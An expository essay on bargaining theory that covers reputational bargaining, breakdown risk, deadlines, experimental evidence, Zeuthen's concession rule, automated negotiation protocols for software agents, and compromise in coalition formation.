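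Suppose A and B in the insist-or-yield game each have a 1 percent chance of being obstinate. As before, each yields at a rate of 0.05 to keep the other indifferent. But only rational agents ever yield, so the longer an agent insists, the more likely it is to be obstinate. Let z be the initial chance that it is. The chance that an agent is still insisting after t periods is e^(−λt), and once this has fallen to z, every rational agent has given way. That takes

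T = −log(z)/λ

periods, where the logarithm is the natural one. Here T is 4.61/0.05, or about 92 periods for each agent. If neither has yielded by then, both are certainly obstinate and they will never agree, but this happens only once in 10,000 encounters. Nearly all the loss comes from delay, and it is still about half the total.

If T differs between the agents, one of them has to yield at the start. Suppose B's chance of being obstinate is only 0.1 percent, so that T is 138 periods for B and 92 for A. After 92 periods, A would certainly be obstinate, while B might still be rational. A rational B would then yield at once, because A never would. But a rational A would foresee this and not yield just beforehand, which contradicts the assumption that A yields at a steady rate. The chance of being rational must therefore reach zero at the same time for both agents.

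For this to happen, B must yield immediately with a probability of 90 percent. If B does not yield then, the probability that it is obstinate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the same as A's, and the two continue on equal terms. B's average payoff is still 1, but A's is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8. So a difference of less than one percentage point in how likely each agent is to be obstinate gives A nearly three times B's average payoff.

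The more patient agent now has the advantage, as expected. Suppose both agents again have a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, but B's discount rate is 0.2 and A's is 0.1. A still has to yield twice as fast as B. But A's reputation for obstinacy also grows twice as fast, because an agent that keeps insisting when it was likely to yield becomes more convincing. T is now 46 periods for A and 92 for B. To catch up, B again has to yield immediately with a probability of 90 percent.

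If B is rational and its opponent follows this equilibrium, B does very slightly worse by insisting forever than by giving way, since it would miss the chance to yield to an opponent who turns out to be obstinate. B therefore gains nothing by never yielding, which makes the strategy stable.

Demanding more makes a bargainer weaker in this model. If A demands more, B gets less by yielding and so loses less by waiting. A then has to yield more slowly to keep B indifferent, and A's reputation for obstinacy takes longer to build. Abreu and Gul show that when A and B can choose among many demands to imitate, and each is very unlikely to be obstinate, A and B choose demands that are almost compatible and agree with little delay. Their shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates, so a bargainer with half the other's discount rate gets two thirds of the pie. Rubinstein's game gives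 the same division if offers are frequent and both sides take equally long to make them.

The loss of half the total in the insist-or-yield game is therefore a special case that depends on the agents being identical and having only two deals to choose from. In the example with unequal patience, reducing the chance of obstinacy from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises the probability that B yields at once from 90 to 99 percent. When the agents are identical, the delay remains however small the chance of obstinacy becomes.

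Abreu and Gul admit that someone could turn their objection to Rubinstein against them, since their own result rests on a slight chance of irrationality. They reply that a small initial suspicion that a bargainer is irrational can grow into near certainty as the bargainer keeps refusing, while slight impatience between offers cannot grow this way. A more specific weakness is that their obstinate bargainers never compromise. Suppose some of them would secretly accept 80 percent of what they demand. The other side could offer 80 percent to find out whom it is facing, and a rational bargainer might do better to refuse and so reveal that it is rational. Who makes offers, and when, could then matter again.

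### When talks may break down

Bargainers may also yield because they fear that the talks will collapse. Rubinstein's mathematics applies unchanged. If two perfectly patient people know that every refusal has a 10 percent chance of ending the talks for good, a payoff one round later is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now. If they care only about their average payoffs, they will again settle on shares of 0.526 and 0.474.

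In that version, the risk is the same however much a bargainer asks for. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, instead lets the risk grow with the bargainers' behaviour. Each of two people chooses a level of toughness, x_1 and x_2, at the same time. A tougher bargainer gets a larger share if they agree but also makes it more likely that they fail. In his first example, the chance of failure is (x_1 + x_2)/12, and the first person's share of a successful deal is x_1/(x_1 + x_2). The first person's average payoff is therefore

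x_1/(x_1 + x_2) − x_1/12.

In the only equilibrium, both bargainers choose a toughness of 3. They split the pie equally when they agree, but talks fail half the time, so each averages 0.25. If one bargainer moved up to 4, their share would rise to 57 percent, but the chance of failure would rise to 58 percent and their average payoff would fall to 0.24.

The split is equal for much the same reason as in Nash's smoothing argument. The bargainer with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so has less reason to get tougher. But in Rasmusen's game the risk of failure need not be small.

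How often the talks fail depends on how sharply the risk rises. If it stays low at first and then climbs steeply, bargainers stop short of the steep part. In Rasmusen's second example, the chance of failure is (x_1 + x_2)^k/(12k), where k sets how sharply the risk climbs. In equilibrium this chance equals 1/(k + 1), so talks fail a third of the time if k is 2 and a sixth of the time if k is 5. Talks also fail more often when more people bargain. With the original formula, the failure rate is 67 percent for three bargainers and 90 percent for ten, because each has a smaller share to lose and mostly puts the others' payoffs at risk.

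The fear of breakdown affects risk-averse people most. Rasmusen calculates that a bargainer who is considerably more risk-averse than the other ends up with about 40 percent of the pie. That person chooses to be less tough, and the other responds by being tougher.

Rasmusen also considers talks that resume after a failure, so that a breakdown only delays agreement. If a round's delay does little harm, people can be very tough. With a discount rate of 5 percent per round, about 82 percent of rounds fail, and agreement takes between five and six rounds on average. Each person's average payoff is 0.41, so together they lose 18 percent of the pie. With a discount rate of 1 percent, 91 percent of rounds fail but the loss is only 9 percent. The loss disappears as the discount rate approaches zero, unlike in the war of attrition, where the winner gets a fixed prize worth fighting for. Rasmusen's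 bargainers end up with equal shares and compete only over small changes in them.

To keep his model simple, Rasmusen assumes, without explaining why, that toughness raises both a bargainer's share and the chance of failure. He also adds a tiny penalty for being tough, which removes equilibria where both bargainers are so tough that the talks are certain to fail and neither can prevent this by softening alone. Without that penalty, his game would have the same kind of no-deal equilibrium as Nash's demand game.

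### Deadlines

Many negotiations have a date after which a deal is worthless, and waiting may do no harm until then. In theory, whoever makes the last offer before a known deadline can demand nearly everything, so both sides have a reason to wait for that moment. If each side knows only its own deadline, an early offer suggests that the sender's deadline is near. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan found that rational agents will then never agree to split the gains, because whoever receives an offer does better to outwait the sender.

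When the exact deadline is uncertain, rational bargainers who may be facing obstinate ones engage in brinkmanship. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), which extends Abreu and Gul's approach to this case, concludes that if obstinate bargainers make fixed demands and are very rare, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient either side is. If obstinate bargainers can follow more complicated strategies, the outcome instead approaches that of an alternating-offers game with the same deadline. The relative cost of delay therefore need not determine the terms when both sides mainly fear running out of time.

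Real negotiators tend to settle late. Williams found in 1983 that 70 percent of the court cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 percent on the day of the trial. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that agreements in laboratory negotiations with a time limit also clustered near the end. This clustering varied less between bargaining situations than other features of the results did.

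A later experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey tested the effect of a tighter deadline. After a general-knowledge quiz, pairs of students bargained over a salary budget by exchanging offers and messages on a computer, and got nothing if they failed to agree. They knew that the better performer had received two thirds in the past, but an equal split was an obvious alternative.

| | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
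|---|---|---|
| **Pairs that failed to agree** | 4 of 89 (4.5%) | 22 of 70 (31.4%) |
| **Agreements in the last tenth of the time** | 41% | 73% |
| **Average number of offers per pair** | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| **Better performer's average share of a deal** | 59% | 60% |

With 45 seconds, 38 percent of pairs failed to reach a deal, though only 21 pairs had that limit. Slow typing alone does not explain the failures, since the students had time to make several offers even under the 90-second limit. Their opening demands were about as far apart as with ten minutes, and those who reached a deal had conceded about as much. The shorter limit left the students less time to discover that the other side would not yield, and it did not make them readier to yield themselves.

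Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. A 1998 review by Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that in most studies people conceded more under time pressure. But in Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003), people responding to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer refused about 60 percent of offers when they had little time, compared with 20 percent when they had plenty. The difference disappeared as people repeated the game with new partners. The Bilkent students played only once and had two competing ideas of a fair split, so experienced bargainers with a clearer standard might reach agreement more often.

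### Do people yield as the theories predict?

In laboratory bargaining games with alternating offers, people often depart from the equilibrium. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) used a two-round game in which the pie shrank to a quarter of its size if the responder refused the first offer. In equilibrium, the first proposer would therefore keep about 75 percent. Newcomers mostly proposed an equal split, but many people who had already been responders asked for about 75 percent when they proposed first. They seem to have learned from the other role how weak a responder's position was.

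Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth (1989) found that most people who refused a first offer then proposed a deal that gave them less money than the one they had refused. A bargainer who cared only about money would have accepted the first offer, so these people objected to its terms strongly enough to refuse it despite the cost of delay.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested whether people imitate obstinate bargainers by including computer players that made a fixed demand and never gave way. People tended to copy the computers' demands, as Abreu and Gul's theory predicts. This supports the claim that people see an advantage in seeming obstinate. It is weaker evidence for the exact rates at which the theory predicts they will give way, because those rates depend on every bargainer being indifferent between giving way and holding out at every moment.

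Outside the laboratory, Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis (2020) studied offers and counter-offers in more than 25 million eBay listings. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as Rubinstein's theory predicts when both sides know each other's preferences. Most of the rest ended late or without a deal, which better fits the models with private information. But buyers and sellers also tended to concede gradually, answering one concession with another, and they favoured prices halfway between the two latest offers. This behaviour is not fully explained by Rubinstein's model, in which agreement is immediate, or by Abreu and Gul's, in which bargainers either insist or give in. Backus and colleagues suggest that the traders were following social norms about how to bargain.

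## Rules that decide who gives way

Two sides that concede gradually, as the eBay traders did, must still work out which of them concedes next. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule in a 1930 book on monopoly and economic conflict, with wage negotiations in mind. Each side calculates the highest risk of breakdown it would accept rather than take the other's current offer. The side with the lower figure makes the next concession.

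### Zeuthen's rule

Suppose A and B have each proposed a deal, and the talks will break down if neither gives way. A can accept B's proposal, or it can insist on its own and risk ending up with its fallback. The highest risk that A would accept is

(A's payoff from its own proposal − A's payoff from B's proposal) / (A's payoff from its own proposal − A's fallback).

The top of the fraction is what A loses by giving way, and the bottom is what A loses if the talks break down. B's limit has the same form.

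Suppose A and B each get 0 if they fail to agree. A proposes a deal that gives 8 to A and 2 to B, and B proposes one that gives 3 to A and 6 to B. A's limit, the highest risk of no agreement it will accept to insist on its own deal, is (8 − 3)/8, or 0.625. At that risk, insisting is worth 0.375 × 8 = 3 to A on average, the same as accepting B's deal. B's limit is (6 − 2)/6, or about 0.667. A's limit is lower, so A concedes.

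Doubling all of A's payoffs would not change A's limit, so the rule works even if the two sides' payoffs have no common unit. The limit does depend on A's fallback. If that were 2 instead of 0, A would lose only 6 in a breakdown, so its limit would be 5/6, or 0.833, and B would have to concede.

*Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the full version, in which each side opens with the deal it likes best. A side that has to concede moves just far enough that the other side's limit becomes the lower of the two.

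| A's payoff | B's payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 19.6 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |

A opens by proposing the first deal and B by proposing the last. A then concedes to (7, 2.8), which makes A's limit 0.571 and B's 0.533, so B has to concede next. B moves to (4, 5.2), A moves to (6, 3.6), and B moves to (5, 4.4), which A accepts.

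### Why the concessions lead to the Nash bargaining solution

The agents agree on the deal with the largest product of gains, which is the Nash bargaining solution for these six deals. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, showed that this result follows from the rule that decides who gives way.

Suppose A's proposal pays a to A and b to B, while B's proposal pays a′ to A and b′ to B. With fallbacks of 0, A's limit is 1 − a′/a and B's is 1 − b/b′. A's limit is therefore the lower one when

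a′/a > b/b′, which is the same as a′b′ > ab.

So the agent that concedes is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product. In the first round, A conceded because its proposal had a product of 16 and B's had 18. The agent that concedes must then make a proposal with a larger product than the other's, so the products keep rising until one agent proposes the deal with the largest product. That agent never has to concede again, and the other has to accept. If the fallbacks are not 0, the same proof works using each agent's gain over its fallback instead of its payoff.

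### Why the lower limit should decide

Zeuthen's argument has a gap. A's limit of 0.625 means that A should give way if B is more than 62.5 percent likely to stand firm. But B's limit of 0.667 is the greatest risk that B would run, not the chance that B will stand firm, so it is not obvious why A should compare the two limits.

Harsanyi filled the gap by assuming that both agents follow the same rule of behaviour and that each correctly estimates the chance that the other will refuse. He also assumed that an agent with more to lose by accepting is never more likely to accept, and that each agent gives way only if doing so brings it more on average than refusing.

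If both estimates are correct, either A gives way and B stands firm, B gives way and A stands firm, or both choose at random, with A refusing 66.7 percent of the time and B 62.5 percent. These match the three equilibria of the insist-or-yield game. Harsanyi's other assumptions leave only the first. If the agent with the higher limit always gave way, as in the second case, an agent could become more likely to accept because it had more to lose by accepting. The third case is similarly odd, because A refuses more often despite having the lower limit.

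Zeuthen's rule is therefore a way of choosing among equilibria and is only as convincing as the assumptions behind it. Schelling (1958) argued in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* that rational expectations alone do not justify assuming symmetry. If a past dispute leads both sides to expect B to give way, B does best to give way, whatever the limits are.

A smaller objection is that the formula ignores the chance that both sides give way at once. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) shows that accounting for this chance does not change who concedes. If a coin toss picks between the two proposals when both sides give way, the first-round limits fall to 0.455 for A and 0.5 for B, but A's is still lower, so A still concedes. The philosopher David Gauthier used a similar ratio in his principle of concession.

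### The monotonic concession protocol

The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin designed a procedure in which software agents can bargain this way, the monotonic concession protocol. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, describe its main principle as never letting an agent demand more than it did before. It works as follows:

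1. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. In the first round they can propose anything.
2. In later rounds, each agent either repeats its last proposal or makes one that is better for the other agent.
3. They agree as soon as one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both do so, a coin toss picks one of the two proposals.
4. If neither concedes in a round, the talks end and both get their fallback.

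If the number of possible deals is limited, the talks must end, because the agents eventually run out of concessions. An agent can tell from its own payoffs whether the other has conceded. But to make a concession itself, it has to know what the other prefers.

The protocol determines which moves are allowed, and Zeuthen's rule specifies which of them an agent should make. When the agents' limits differ, neither gains by ignoring the rule. If the agent with the lower limit refuses to concede, the other also refuses, and both get their fallback.

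### The last step

The rule stops being an equilibrium when the limits are equal and the agents are one step from a deal. Suppose A and B are dividing nine coins, and each asks for five and offers four to the other. Both limits are 0.2, so under the rule both concede. Each then offers five coins to the other, a coin toss decides which offer is used, and each agent gets 4.5 coins on average. But if A knows that B will concede, A can get five by not conceding. If neither concedes, they both get nothing.

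This is the insist-or-yield game with a smaller payoff for insisting. In the original game, both limits are 2/3, so under Zeuthen's rule both agents yield, and either would gain by insisting instead. The rule works when the two sides differ in some way, but it fails when they are alike, which is when they most need help deciding who yields.

Schelling's 1958 paper suggests that the problem is not limited to this protocol. He imagines two people bargaining under identical rules, with a midnight deadline. Changing an offer takes a little time, so each person has a last moment to change theirs. Because the rules are identical, that moment is the same for both, and they make their final offers without seeing each other's. Either person can force this final blind choice by refusing every earlier deal, however long they talk.

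Letting one agent move first in the last step would guarantee a deal, but it would also give the agents a reason to fight over who goes first, as in a commitment race.

### Two repairs

One repair keeps Zeuthen's rule until the last step, then has each agent insist with the probability that makes the other indifferent between insisting and yielding. With nine coins, that probability is 1/9. Both agents insist at once, and the talks fail, about 1.2 percent of the time, and each agent averages 4.44 coins instead of 4.5. With 99 coins, where each asks for 50, the talks fail about once in 10,000 times. But in the insist-or-yield game, which consists only of that last step, the agents still fail to agree a quarter of the time. Endriss notes that this repair makes the strategy stable by giving up some efficiency.

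The other fix is Rosenschein and Zlotkin's one-step protocol. Each agent proposes one deal, and the deal with the larger product of gains wins, with a coin toss if the products are equal. An agent's best strategy is to propose the deal it likes most among those with the largest product. When two agents divide nine coins, each asks for five, which gives a product of 20, and the toss decides between their proposals. An agent that asked for six would lose because its deal would have a product of 18.

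This protocol is stable and efficient, and it takes only one round. In the insist-or-yield game, it gives each agent 2 on average. But it succeeds by changing the game so that two incompatible demands lead to a coin toss instead of a breakdown, and insisting is no longer dangerous. In his lecture, Endriss asks why anyone would agree to use such a protocol.

Both versions also give agents a reason to lie about what they stand to gain. In an example from the same lecture, Ann and Bob deliver letters from a post office. Each has letters for two addresses, one 2 km away and the other 1 km away in the opposite direction. Each would walk 6 km alone. If they split the work, the one who goes to the far address saves 2 km and the other saves 4 km. The product of their savings is 8 whoever takes the far address, so they toss a coin and each saves 3 km on average.

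If Bob hides his letter for the near address, he seems to need only a 4 km round trip to the far one. Taking the far job would then apparently save him nothing and give a product of 0, so the rule sends Ann there instead. Bob goes to the near address, where he also delivers the hidden letter, and is certain to save 4 km.

With three or more agents, a concession is harder to define because a proposal can be better for one opponent and worse for another. Endriss compares seven definitions. If a proposal only has to be better for at least one opponent, an agent can alternate between two proposals forever without giving ground. The other six definitions guarantee that the talks end, but not that they end in a deal. Aknine and Shehory later designed a protocol for compromise among several software agents.

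### Conceding as little as possible

Zeuthen's rule assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein examined what happens when each agent's limit is private and each concedes only as much as it thinks necessary.

In one example, two robots want to rearrange the same set of blocks. Either could reach its goal in two moves if it were alone. But the goals interfere, and achieving both takes eight moves, six for one robot and two for the other. The robots can use a lottery to decide which of them makes six moves. Each has a private limit on how many moves its goal is worth.

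The robots first declare their limits. If these add up to at least eight, the robots share the work so that both seem to gain equally. A robot that declares a lower limit therefore does less work, but if both declare limits that are too low, there is no deal.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's minimal-concession strategy splits the extra work equally. The joint plan takes four more moves than the two robots would need separately, so each declares a limit of four moves, its own two plus half of the extra four. A robot whose true limit is lower declares that limit instead.

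If both goals are worth at least four moves, the strategy is efficient and stable. The declarations add up to exactly eight, and each robot makes four moves on average. A robot that declared less would lose the deal, and one that declared more would have to do more work.

If A's goal is worth six moves and B's only three, the strategy fails. A declares four and B declares three, and the total of seven is too low for a deal. Yet both could have gained from one, since their true limits add up to nine. The result is also unstable, because A could have declared five, made five moves on average, and still gained the value of one move. But A doesn't know B's limit, so it cannot tell that it needed to concede more.

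A more generous strategy would avoid this breakdown but would not be stable. Suppose each robot declares six or its true limit, whichever is lower. Six is all eight moves minus the two that the other robot would have made alone. A then declares six and B declares three. They agree, and A makes 5.5 moves on average, but A would do better to declare five. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture that minimal concessions would work here if the robots could also toss a coin over whose goal to achieve.

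A procedure that lets agents keep negotiating after low declarations can have a similar problem. Suppose two agents need the same errand done. It costs 4, and getting it done is worth 3 to each, so neither would do it alone. A strict procedure ends the talks when both agents declare less than the cost of acting alone. This is stable but wasteful, because the errand never gets done. A tolerant procedure is efficient because it lets them continue, and if both are honest, they toss a coin and each pays 2 on average. But A can gain by understating its limit. If B declares 3 and A declares 1, A pays only 1 and B pays 3. Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that agents may rarely exploit this in practice, because they would have to know a lot about each other to do it safely.

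### The multimatum

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, designed a procedure with a stronger guarantee. Its only subgame-perfect outcomes are compromises, so the parties don't have to coordinate on a good equilibrium. The name refers to an ultimatum with many options:

1. The first party offers a set of policies.
2. The second party either picks one, which settles the matter, or rejects the whole set.
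3. If it rejects the set, it must offer a set of its own that is at least as large.
4. The first party must pick a policy from that second set.

Without the size requirement, the second party could reject everything and then offer only its favourite policy. Under the requirement, the less choice the first party offers, the less choice it may get in return.

Suppose the policies are the numbers from 0 to 1. A wants the lowest number possible, B wants the highest, and A makes the first offer. If A offers everything from 0 to 0.4, B can accept and pick 0.4, or reject and offer everything from 0.6 to 1, which is just as large. A would then pick 0.6, which B prefers to 0.4, so B rejects A's offer. If A offers everything from 0 to 0.7, B accepts and picks 0.7.

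If A offers everything from 0 to s, B can get s by accepting or 1 − s by rejecting, and it takes whichever is higher. A wants the higher number to be as low as possible, so it sets s at 1/2, and B then picks 1/2. A could not do better with a set of another shape, because any set of length s contains a policy at or above s.

Echenique and Núñez score a policy for each party by the share of all policies that the party considers no better than it. A compromise is a policy that makes the lower of the two shares as large as possible. At 1/2, both shares are 50 percent. If B's favourite policy were 1/2 instead of 1, the compromise would be 1/3, and both shares would be two thirds. They prove that the two shares are always equal and at least 50 percent, provided that at every compromise each party would prefer some other policy close by.

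This definition depends on how the parties measure the size of a set of policies. Suppose two people are choosing a speed limit between 20 and 60 miles per hour for a 60-mile road, and one wants the lowest limit while the other wants the highest. If they measure sets by speed, the compromise is 40 miles per hour. If they measure by travel time, which ranges from one to three hours, the compromise is two hours, or 30 miles per hour. Echenique and Núñez prove that any Pareto-optimal policy that is neither side's favourite is the compromise under some measure. The parties could therefore have the same dispute over which measure to use.

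The procedure also has no disagreement point. Neither party can walk away, and the first party must choose from the last set offered, so the talks always end in agreement. Echenique and Núñez leave a version with an outside option to future work. Their procedure works for only two parties, and they have not yet tested it with real people, who might reject an offer because they find it unfair.

### Who would impose such a rule

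In *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine the companies that build software agents choosing the rules. Designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meet to decide how their handheld assistants will schedule appointments with each other. One designer wants quick agreements, another wants protection against manipulation, and a third cares most about the average result. They agree on a standard, and each company then builds its own agents.

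The designers can check whether an agent follows the protocol, but they cannot easily control the strategy another company programs into it. This is why Zlotkin and Rosenschein want the recommended strategy to be stable. They don't need every equilibrium to be good, because the designers can choose a good one together at the meeting. Echenique and Núñez cannot rely on such a meeting. Their example is the bitter dispute between Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus, who were both consuls of Rome in 59 BC. They suggest that the senate could have enforced the multimatum without knowing what either man wanted.

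A designer has a selfish reason to accept a fair rule if its agents will be on both sides of many similar disputes. In the insist-or-yield game, an agent earns more on average under the one-step protocol than it would if each side insisted half the time or if they fought a war of attrition. The designers gain by choosing the rule before they know who will win each coin toss.

Someone must also make the agents keep to the result of the coin toss. Otherwise the loser, which gets 1 and would like to reopen the talks, can go back to insisting, and the dispute isn't settled. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build their agents to keep public commitments, and that others can monitor and enforce this if necessary.

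A side that expects to do well without a rule has less reason to accept one. If B's agents always yield, A's designer gets 3 in every encounter and would do worse by agreeing to toss a coin. Similarly, a consul who expected to get his way would not have volunteered for the multimatum, so the senate would have had to force it on him.

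## Software agents that compromise to form coalitions

When no rule decides who gives way, each agent has to choose how much to yield. Using simulations, Kraus, Shehory and Taase (2004) concluded in *The Advantages of Compromising in Coalition Formation with Incomplete Information* that a self-interested software agent should settle for about 80 percent of what it considers an equal share of the profit, and that no agent gains by departing from this strategy when all the others follow it.

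### A race to form coalitions

The simulated agents are businesses that respond to requests for proposals. A customer offers a price for each of several tasks, and each task consists of several subtasks. The customer pays nothing for an unfinished task. An agent can do only one subtask at a time, so the agents have to form coalitions. Each agent knows which subtasks the others can do, but its own costs are private. The negotiation proceeds in rounds:

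1. A central manager puts the agents in random order. On its turn, an agent either accepts a proposal it has received or makes one, naming the members of a coalition, their subtasks and their payments.
2. If all the proposed members accept, the coalition forms and applies for its task. The first coalition to apply gets the task, and the manager chooses at random between coalitions that apply in the same round.
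3. The members of successful coalitions leave. The price of every remaining task falls, and the other agents try again.

An agent that holds out therefore risks two losses. Its task becomes less valuable, and its possible partners may join someone else.

To decide what to propose, an agent first ranks the coalitions it could join. An agent using the "marginal" strategy prefers the coalition with the highest estimated profit, while one using the "expert" strategy prefers coalitions in which it can do subtasks that few other members could do. The agent then estimates the profit of its top coalition and divides it equally.

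In Kraus and colleagues' model, an agent demands its cost plus a fraction, α, of its estimated equal share of the profit. An agent with an α of 1 does not compromise. Suppose a task pays 150 and its three subtasks usually cost 20, 30 and 50. The profit is 50, so an equal share is 16.67. The agent with a cost of 20 would demand 36.67 if its α were 1. If its α were 0.8, it would demand 33.33 and leave the other 3.33 to its partners.

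The example also shows that private costs can block a deal by giving agents slightly different estimates of an equal share, and that a willingness to compromise can prevent this. Suppose the first agent's true cost is 22 instead of 20. A partner who doesn't know this offers it 36.67, leaving it a profit of 14.67. But the agent puts the total cost at 102 and an equal share of the profit at 16, so it refuses if its α is 1. With an α of 0.8, it needs a profit of only 12.8 and accepts.

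### What the simulations found

Kraus and colleagues used six settings, ranging from six agents and two three-part tasks to 16 agents and five four-part tasks. For each setting, they generated up to 1,500 random configurations of costs and abilities. The usual cost of a subtask was between 1 and 99, and each task paid 1.5 times the total usual cost of its subtasks. With complete information, agents knew one another's actual costs; with incomplete information, they knew only the usual costs, which typically differed from the actual ones by about 2.

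In the first experiment, one agent varied its α while the others demanded their full share. With incomplete information, the lone compromiser did best relative to the others when α was 0.8. With complete information it did best at 0.9, though the difference from 0.8 was not statistically significant. An agent that demanded 102 percent of its share did much worse than the rest. Demanding the full share is therefore not a stable strategy in these simulations, because a single agent gains by asking for less.

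An agent can gain by asking for less if this makes it more likely to join a coalition. If it gives up a fifth of its share, it comes out ahead on average when its chance of joining rises by more than a quarter, for example from 60 percent to more than 75 percent. When an agent refuses a deal, the others can replace it, unlike in the insist-or-yield game, where it still has the same opponent.

Kraus and colleagues then asked whether agents would keep compromising once everyone did. If all agents had an α of 0, they would accept every proposal at once and their average gain would be high, but a free rider could profit by demanding more. The researchers looked for a value between the extremes that would remove this incentive, and found that when all the other agents used 0.8, an agent did not gain by using a different value.

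Whether compromise makes the whole group better off depends on what the agents know. With incomplete information, agents that all used an α of 0.8 earned significantly more on average than agents that all used an α of 1. With complete information, compromise raised the gains of agents that used the expert ranking, but not of those that used the marginal ranking, which was the better of the two. This suggests that a lone compromiser with complete information gains mostly by taking coalition places that other agents would have filled, rather than by creating new profit.

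The amount of time pressure in the simulations is unclear. Kraus and colleagues give the discount factor as 0.01. If this means that prices fell by 1 percent a round, the price in the example would drop from 150 to 148.50 and the profit from 50 to 48.50. The agents would lose 3 percent of their profit by waiting a round, and could wait about 40 rounds before the task stopped being worth doing. But the paper's formula multiplies the price by the discount factor, which would leave a price of 1.50 after one round. Any delay would then make the task not worth doing, and the finding that compromise is profitable would be much less surprising.

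### How stable the compromise is

Kraus and colleagues call their result an experimental equilibrium. To test a strategy, they gave it to every agent but one and checked whether the remaining agent could gain by using a different strategy. This is the same idea as a stable strategy, except that it covers only the alternatives they tried. They acknowledge that they might have to recompute the equilibrium when a new strategy is introduced.

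An agent could instead behave differently when it proposes and when it responds. In the example, an agent that knew its partners would settle for 80 percent of an equal share could offer them 13.33 each and keep 23.33 for itself, while still accepting modest offers from others. A single value of α cannot describe this strategy. The strategy might fail because a compromising rival would offer the same partners about 18.33 each, and they would choose the better proposal. The reported experiments do not show whether it would fail.

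The paper also calls an α of 0.8 a "dominant strategy", but its evidence supports only an equilibrium among the strategies tried. A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other whatever the other agents do. In the reported tests of α, the other agents either all demanded their full share or all demanded 80 percent of it. If the others demanded nothing, an agent could presumably demand its full share and still find partners.

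The study is also limited because agents could not leave a coalition once it had formed. Without that rule, A and B might abandon C for a better deal, as they could when the core was empty. Kraus and colleagues measured the incentive to leave by comparing, for each pair of members, how much each could gain in some other coalition without its partner. The member with the better alternative can demand half the difference, up to everything its partner has. A higher average demand means a stronger incentive to leave.

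| How agents divide the profit | Average demand, incomplete information | Average demand, complete information |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares, no compromise** | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| **Equal shares, α of 0.8** | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| **In proportion to costs, no compromise** | 5.33 | 5.47 |
| **Kernel, no compromise** | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| **Kernel, α of 0.8** | 2.14 | 1.76 |

The kernel is a way of dividing profit that eliminates these demands. The agents only approximated it, so some demands remained. For comparison, an average equal share in these simulations is about 25.

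Compromise increased agents' incentive to leave their coalitions under both dividing rules they combined with it. A strategy can therefore be stable even when the coalitions it produces are not. The kernel produced the coalitions that agents had the least incentive to leave, but it was not a stable strategy, because a single agent gained by proposing equal shares when all the others used the kernel. The kernel often gives weak agents nothing, so they have little reason to accept its proposals. Its main advantage is also of no use under a protocol that forbids coalitions from breaking up.

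### Would two agents really form no coalition?

Kraus and colleagues assumed that designers could find the best value of α by experiment before the agents met. In *Coalition Formation: Concessions, Task Relationships and Complexity Reduction* (2005), Aknine and Shehory designed a protocol for agents that don't know this value in advance and move toward a compromise by conceding gradually. Their agents were part of a European project to detect racist websites. Each agent applied one linguistic test, and several had to combine their tests to judge a document. The agents only had to rank possible arrangements, not assign them numerical payoffs.

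In their example, two agents choose among arrangements E1 to E6. If they fail to agree, they stay in their present state, E0. They rank the options as follows, from best to worst:

- Agent 1: E6, then E3 and E4 (tied), then E2, then E1 and E0 (tied). It rejects E5 as worse than E0.
- Agent 2: E1, then E2 and E3 (tied), then E4, then E5, then E0. It rejects E6 as worse than E0.

Agent 1 proposes E6, which agent 2 rejects. Agent 2 then proposes E1. Agent 1 does not rule out E1, but replies with E3 and E4. Agent 2 prefers E3 to E4, so it can now accept E3 or wait for agent 1 to give way and accept E1. Aknine and Shehory comment that classical game theory might lead the two agents to "an equilibrium where no coalition is formed", and that it is in their interest for one of them to yield.

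The rankings do not support this comment at this point in the talks. Suppose each agent now chooses once, either to insist or to accept the other's proposal. The table lists agent 1's payoff first, and a higher number means only that an agent likes the outcome more.

| | Agent 2 insists on E1 | Agent 2 accepts E3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists on E3** | E0: 0, 0 | E3: 2, 3 |
| **Agent 1 accepts E1** | E1: 0, 4 | E1 or E3 |

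If both agents insist, no coalition forms, but this is not an equilibrium because agent 2 could move from 0 to 3 by accepting E3. Agent 1 has no such reason to yield, because E1 is no better for it than E0. (The paper's text describes agent 2 as indifferent between E1 and E0, but according to the rankings it is agent 1.) There is an equilibrium in which agent 1 accepts E1, but accepting is never better for agent 1 than insisting, and it is worse if agent 2 is ready to accept E3.

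In this example, Zeuthen's rule requires agent 2 to concede, whatever numbers one assigns to the rankings. Agent 1 would accept any risk of breakdown rather than take E1, so its risk limit is 1. Agent 2's limit is lower because it prefers E3 to E0.

Agent 2 may not know this, since the protocol does not require agents to reveal their full rankings. Agent 2 might therefore wait for agent 1 to concede, as in a war of attrition, although agent 1 would gain nothing by doing so.

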